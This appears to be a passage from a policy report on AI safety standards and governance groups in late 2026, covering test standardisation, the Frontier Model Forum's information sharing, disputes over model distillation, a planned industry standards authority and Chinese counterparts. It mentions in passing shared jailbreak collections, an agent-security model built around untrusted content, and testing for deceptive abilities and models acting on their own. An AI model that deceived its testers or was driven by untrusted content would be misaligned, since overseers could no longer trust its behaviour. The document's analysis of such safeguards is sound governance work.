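Critics can fairly object that standards are too slow for AI. A developer that releases a major model every six months would release six during a three-year SC 42 project. Under SC 42's own plan, a standard for testing systems that keep learning after release is at least five years away. By then, the tasks in a dangerous-capability test could be so easy that the test no longer distinguishes between models.

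The committee could avoid much of this problem by standardising the parts of a test that change slowly. A standard reporting form could require the number of attempts, the tools, the time allowed and the scoring method, whatever the tasks were. A faster body, such as MLCommons, could replace the tasks every few months. This would make results comparable without waiting for a new international vote. It would not settle the threshold, the part that costs developers money and on which they are least likely to agree.

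Sharing the tasks can also be dangerous, because the answer key to a test on biological weapons could help someone make such a weapon. Export controls may restrict transfer of the key.

Each country could therefore keep its own questions and use a common open model to compare the difficulty of the two tests. This is possible but less precise than it sounds. Suppose each side has 100 secret tasks, and the open model has an even chance of solving any of them. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is

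√(0.25/100 + 0.25/100) ≈ 0.07,

so the scores could easily differ by 14 percentage points through chance alone. To reduce that margin to 5 points, each side would need about 770 tasks. That is feasible for short questions but very expensive for hacking exercises that take a skilled person several days to build.

Distrust of the other side's results is a more serious obstacle. On 8 September 2026, less than two weeks before the talks in New York, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output. China called the accusation groundless. Amid such disputes, each government may suspect that the other's testers exaggerate the dangers of foreign models and test their own less rigorously.

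Rival states can check test results for open models by repeating the tests. If CAISI published its full method, a Chinese laboratory could run it on the same DeepSeek weights and challenge any result it could not reproduce. A tester from a third country, such as Singapore, could also help. Singapore has experience testing models in both English and Mandarin and belongs to the network that excludes China, so it could pass methods between the two sides. Beijing might still object to Singapore's closeness to American institutes.

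None of this works well for a closed model before release. Only the developer and the testers it chooses can run the model, and a careless test that found no danger would look much like evidence of safety. A record of the effort spent on testing would help, but outsiders would still have to trust that the testers used their best methods. Yet the period before release is when the developer decides whether to delay, and when its rival most needs to know whether the testing was honest.

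## Frontier AI safety bodies with members from one side only

American developers share some of what they learn about dangerous models before release, but only with one another. Their main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium of six American members. Three of them are planning a second organisation to set rules for testing. Chinese companies have made their own joint promises under the guidance of a state institute.

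### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in the summer of 2023 and invited other companies to join, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). Amazon and Meta have since joined. The Forum is a non-profit industry association under American tax law. Its members fund it through fees and supply its operating board, according to its *Our mission*, and it does not lobby. It focuses on risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced hacking.

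In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, the Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), told a House subcommittee that the Forum had put more than $10 million into security research and evaluations. The Forum also publishes technical reports and shorter briefs. A February 2026 report covers how to manage advanced hacking risks within a frontier safety framework. A June brief divides the security of AI agents into four layers: the model, the software around it, the environment it runs in and the outside tools it can use. The first two can fail in unpredictable ways, so Meserole recommends firm limits on the environment and tools. For riskier uses, a company can avoid giving any single agent the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send messages out.

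Chinese developers can read and use this advice without joining the Forum. The Forum's published rules do not provide for inspections, so outsiders cannot tell how closely its members follow the advice.

### Could a Chinese company join?

Nothing in the Forum's published entry criteria mentions nationality. As they stood in September 2024, the criteria in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* required an applicant to:

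- show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale;
- publicly acknowledge the risks of such models and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing them;
- have safety reviews that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment";
- support safety research, including evaluations by outsiders;
- take part in the Forum's work and help to pay for it for at least three years.

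Several Chinese companies could probably meet the first requirement. The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so a developer can trail the leaders by several months and still qualify. Moonshot's Kimi K3 rivalled more expensive systems from OpenAI and Anthropic when it was released in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

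The requirement to publish guidelines is a bigger obstacle, because Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu still had no published safety frameworks in June 2026. Chinese companies have begun to publish reports on individual models, which come closer to meeting the requirement but don't set a policy for all of a company's models. The Forum's criteria also require a review process that can stop a release, and the Chinese industry's commitments don't require one.

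The rules therefore do not exclude Chinese firms, but the Forum might still reject one. The criteria are general enough to leave room for discretion, and the board consists of the applicant's competitors. Neither the criteria nor the membership list shows whether a Chinese company has ever applied. Developers may also be missing for reasons other than nationality, since xAI and Mistral are not members either.

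### What members tell one another

In March 2025 the member firms signed an agreement to share safety information confidentially. Sharing is voluntary, so a member that does not disclose a serious flaw does not break the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sets out three categories of information, and the last column of the table shows how the export rules and political disputes described earlier bear on each.

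| Category | Examples | Difficulty if a Chinese firm joined |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, corrupted training data | A detailed report to a firm on the Entity List may need a licence |
| Threats | Attackers, their methods and signs of an attack | The suspects may include the Chinese member itself |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with weapons, hacking, models acting on their own | Test methods may need a licence, and the results may interest a rival's armed forces |

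The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The update gave no figures for how often members shared information or how many flaws they fixed as a result, so the evidence that members carried out the agreement is the Forum's own account.

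Some of this information may also reach the American government. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes developers voluntarily briefing government agencies on new capabilities, emerging threats or early test results. Many developers already have their own channels to CAISI, according to Meserole. A Chinese member would have to assume that the American government could learn what it told the Forum. An American company would have a similar worry about sharing information with a body run by China's industry ministry.

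### The effort to stop model copying

By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that copied their models, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). This use sets the Forum directly against Chinese developers. The copying method is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Distillation is common and often legitimate, but American companies object when competitors do it on a large scale and in breach of the American companies' terms of service.

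*The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the hawkish Washington think tank FDD, says the companies announced the effort. Bloomberg's account relies on anonymous sources, so how the arrangement works is less certain. But two months later Meserole made the Forum's position clear by describing "adversarial distillation" as a threat to American infrastructure and asking for legal guidance on it. Companies are unsure how much they may share under antitrust law. FDD notes that American regulators said in 2014 that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to violate that law, with an exception for information that could affect prices.

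There is a real safety argument for this work. Distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards, and if the developer of the student model then releases its weights, anyone can use those abilities. There is also good evidence of copying. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated ways of using the output of American models.

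The companies also have a commercial motive, because the student models compete with theirs and are often cheaper or free. In July, China's commerce ministry said that many American companies distilled Chinese models too (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026). In September, it threatened countermeasures if Washington used its accusations of copying to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

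Whoever is right, the Forum can no longer claim to be neutral between American and Chinese developers. If DeepSeek joined, it would share its weaknesses with companies looking for evidence against it. The other members would be just as reluctant to describe their detection methods in front of DeepSeek. BGI could stay in the DNA-screening consortium after its American listing partly because the members were looking for dangerous customers, not investigating one another.

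Moving the anti-copying work to another organisation would remove one obstacle to admitting Chinese developers to the Forum, though not the legal ones. The Forum could then concentrate on dangers that those developers also face. The work could go to a government-led centre for sharing information about AI threats, which the Trump administration proposed in July 2025. In February 2026, however, an official said there was no timeline for creating it, according to FDD.

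### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The planned second body began as a proposal in a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and a US-led standards body would test them for dangerous hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of deploying a model in the United States.

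The Trump administration was considering a similar plan at the time. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to Claims Journal. Predictability was one attraction for the companies, because in June the government had abruptly restricted two of Anthropic's models, and OpenAI had made significant changes to another model at the government's request.

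The plan then lost its federal backing. A draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration, according to a report by The Information cited in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised Trump against a standards body, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026).

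Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decided to go ahead with a standards body without government oversight, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They had been discussing the idea before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown on 12 September, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days after Amodei's call. The body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. In late September 2026 it was still a plan, which the companies hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. They were considering well-known people to run it but had not explained how it would enforce its standards.

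The White House also chose self-regulation. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with it that calls for independent audits and "robust internal controls" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary. All six signers are American. The accord could give the new body useful work, because companies that promise independent audits need a way to decide who is qualified to do them.

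### What FINRA has and the new body would lack

The three companies have modelled their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokerage firms. Nearly all firms that trade securities for the public must join it under federal law. FINRA examines their records and conduct, and can fine, suspend or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

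| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The companies' plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must firms take part? | Yes, to do business with the public | Eventually, to deploy models in the United States | No legal requirement |
| Who supervises it? | The SEC | The federal government | No government body |
| What can happen to a firm that breaks the rules? | Fine, suspension or expulsion | Loss of the American market, once review is compulsory | Not yet specified |

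Compulsory membership gives the other powers their force. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer gains $200 million by skipping a month of tests, and that auditors catch half of such cases. A fine deters the developer only if

0.5 × fine > $200 million,

so the fine must exceed $400 million. If auditors caught one case in ten, the fine would have to exceed $2 billion. A developer facing either penalty could leave a voluntary body and keep selling its models. A broker that leaves FINRA loses the right to do business with the public.

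The new body could deter members from resigning in other ways. Large customers or insurers might require its certificate, or a state government might write its standards into law. Without such outside pressure, it would resemble the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, whose members had little to fear from breaking its codes.

Even an AI safety body with FINRA's full powers would probably rely on industry money for testing, since Hassabis argued that only substantial funding could attract skilled staff and provide enough computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations compares this arrangement to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA limits this danger by giving public representatives a majority on its board. The Council's proposal for AI goes further, barring industry money from defining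 what counts as safe but letting companies pay for shared testing tools.

Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, Stan reported. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez accepts that AI needs rules but disputes who should write them. Cohere competes with these companies, but it is based in an allied country, so his complaint shows that a club can lose the trust of outsiders in allied countries as well as in China.

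### The Paris Call

A third group has members from several allied countries. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The countries included France and Canada, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

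The American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. Google is one of the three companies planning the Standards Authority, so even close partners did not all accept a fairly undemanding text. Without either government, the group could be easier for China to approach than one led from Washington, but neither government has promised to act on the alerts.

### Chinese counterparts

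On 4 November 2026, the state research institute CAICT and 19 other organisations launched a "self-discipline convention" for AI agents at a conference in Wuzhen. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) names Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi among the founders. Some of the convention's eight measures concern safety, such as verifying agents, defending them against attack and protecting users. Others promote the industry by connecting different companies' agents, speeding up their use in factories and widening access to the technology.

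The founders agreed to oversight by industry associations and the public, who are unlikely to uncover much about unreleased systems. An institute of the industry ministry leads the convention, so it is partly a government effort. The ministry's involvement could make companies take their promises more seriously than they would a voluntary pledge, but it could also make foreign companies less willing to join.

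The measures on connecting and verifying agents could matter most for relations with American developers. If CAICT's group builds one system of trusted identities and American companies build another, an agent approved in Shanghai might be unable to work with one in San Francisco. Huawei has a reason to keep the two systems compatible because it belongs to both the Chinese convention and the American-based foundation that maintains shared agent software.

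China has also founded an intergovernmental body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, and Beijing launched it a year later with 29 members. Its members are states, so it does not replace a consortium of developers. It could still influence private standards, for instance if its members bought only AI systems that met a standard the organisation had endorsed.

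The table applies the four steps to the private and mixed groups as they stood in late 2026.

| | Participation | Adoption | Implementation | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six American companies | All signed the sharing agreement | Members have shared information, by the Forum's own account | No inspections in its published rules |
| Standards Authority | Three American companies planning it | No published standards by late September | Not started | Certified outside auditors planned |
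| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | A general text without deadlines | Too early to judge | Outside testing "where appropriate" |
| CAICT agent convention | 20 founding organisations, led by a Chinese state institute | Eight broad measures | Too early to judge | Industry associations and the public |

### The case for starting with a club

Supporters of limiting membership to one side argue that members need to trust one another before they can exchange anything useful. A description of an unpatched jailbreak also explains how to carry out the attack, so Anthropic and OpenAI are more likely to share one with a company under the same laws, which they could sue for misusing it, than with a competitor they suspect of copying their models. Export controls also favour one-sided membership, because American companies can discuss unpublished test methods with each other without a licence.

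A small group should also be able to act faster, but the Forum's advantage over SC 42 is smaller than you would expect from the difference in size. The Forum has six members, whereas a draft standard in SC 42 goes to dozens of national bodies and usually takes about three years. The Forum's founders still needed about 20 months after launching it to sign the sharing agreement, even though they all came from one country and were mostly exchanging information they had reason to want.

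The Frontier Model Forum could later extend its work beyond its members. In February 2026 it said it intended to try sharing information with outside companies, beginning with other frontier developers. Governments can also help make an industry group's practices more widely acceptable. Britain's AI Security Institute is working with developers on voluntary practices that could later inform formal standards, according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

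This sequence has precedents. BGI's gene-synthesis company joined the DNA-screening consortium more than seven years after the consortium was founded and accepted a protocol that others had written. European companies developed GSM, and a wider group that came to include China later built on it in 3GPP. In both cases the newcomers gained something by joining. A Chinese AI developer would gain early warnings of jailbreaks, since a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others.

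The argument for a safety body acting without China is much stronger for testing before release than for a long pause in training. Suppose the best Chinese model is 150 days behind the best American one. A 30-day review before release would cut the American developer's lead to 120 days, but the loss would not grow with each release if the developer trained its next model during the review. If the body's members stopped training for six months while Chinese developers carried on, they would lose the whole lead.

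In his essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei wrote that the United States should hold back China's progress, partly through chip controls, but that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both describe the American lead as a matter of national security, and both want to work with China on safety.

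### The case against

Chinese officials and experts see this combination as containment. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to Amodei's essay by warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and calling for all parties to develop AI openly and inclusively. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, said the American companies wanted to turn temporary leads into "lasting institutional barriers". Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that audits and tests would burden latecomers more than leaders. Zhang and Liu both spoke to the state-run Global Times for *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), which quoted no Chinese expert who disagreed.

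These comments were about the proposed slowdown, not the Standards Authority in particular, and a state newspaper has reason to quote critics of the United States. But the suspicion has some basis in what American executives have written. In his essay, Amodei asks for restrictions on Chinese developers' chips and limits on the pace of their work. A Chinese company could reasonably doubt that a safety body founded by the same executives would treat it fairly. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump who is not sympathetic to Beijing, also called the slowdown proposal regulatory capture.

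Beijing has not rejected cooperation. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in September that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI, ABC News reported. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, writes that Beijing wants an equal role when countries set standards. Joining later would not give it that role, because the founders will already have chosen the tests, the thresholds and probably the auditors. A newcomer can influence revisions, but it must first accept the text its competitors wrote.

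Chinese coverage of the Standards Authority has sometimes been more practical. Sina's *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026) carries a financial news report that questioned whether the body could gain wide industry acceptance and how it would divide work with government regulators. American critics have raised both questions too, so some doubts about the plan have little to do with US-China rivalry.

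Critics also fear that two separate bodies will lead to two lasting standards. Each side would train auditors, build test software and write its own rules into contracts and laws, and changing course would become more expensive every year. Separate test methods need not be permanent, because a laboratory can run a second set of tests on the same model fairly cheaply. Lists of approved auditors or trusted agent identities are harder to merge, because each side would have to accept the judgement of an institution under the other's government.

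The Council on Foreign Relations expects even allied officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body decide international standards. A group of three American companies may therefore need wider membership before it can represent the West, let alone attract China.

### Compulsory review and Chinese developers

Hassabis's original proposal could have applied to Chinese companies without making them members. If developers had to pass a review before deploying models in the United States, a Chinese company that wanted American customers would have to pass it too. Chinese developers have a lot to lose in that market. Global Times cites figures from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, showing that Chinese models account for 41 percent of its downloads, more than American models. It also reports that nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies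 opposed possible restrictions on Chinese models.

But the reviewers would need access to a model before its release, so a Chinese developer would have to show its model to an American body, possibly under a Chinese export licence. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that such a body would quickly produce findings valuable to national security, some of which the government might classify. The developer might then be unable to see the full results for its own model. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because Americans could download an open model from a foreign website even if it had not passed.

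A testing rule that applied equally to American and Chinese models might spread testing faster than an invitation to join a safety body. It would also be the easiest kind of rule to turn into a trade barrier, since a reviewer could delay a foreign competitor by asking for another test. A right of appeal to a tester in a third country would make the rule more credible, but the American government might not allow it if it regarded the findings as secret.

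### What has crossed so far

Of these groups, only the Forum has existed long enough for a fair test of whether its practices spread to the other side. It has no Chinese members. In February 2026 it said that its member firms were sharing information and that sharing with other companies was planned. At that point, the agreement itself had not extended to Chinese companies.

It is harder to tell whether Chinese developers have adopted the Forum's published advice. A Chinese engineer can follow a guide to agent security without telling anyone. A Chinese company that adopted risk thresholds like those in the Forum's reports could also have taken them from Anthropic's framework or the Seoul commitments. Shanghai AI Lab's use of British testing software is much clearer evidence of a safety practice moving between the two sides. A government institute made that software freely available, and the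 lab did not have to join an organization to use it.

Practices could also spread from China to American companies, but the Chinese agent convention was only a month old in early December 2026. Its measures on verifying and connecting agents are most likely to interest those companies, if CAICT publishes specifications detailed enough to build from.

The Forum's ideas could reach Chinese developers through an international standard, without those developers joining the Forum. INCITS, an American standards committee, is drafting a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI, which Meserole cites among current efforts to standardise safety frameworks. INCITS also organises American participation in the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology, so the United States could propose the finished text to SC 42, where Chinese experts could amend it and China could vote on it. The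 process would be slow, and the thresholds might be dropped, but Chinese developers would be adopting a standard their country had helped to write.
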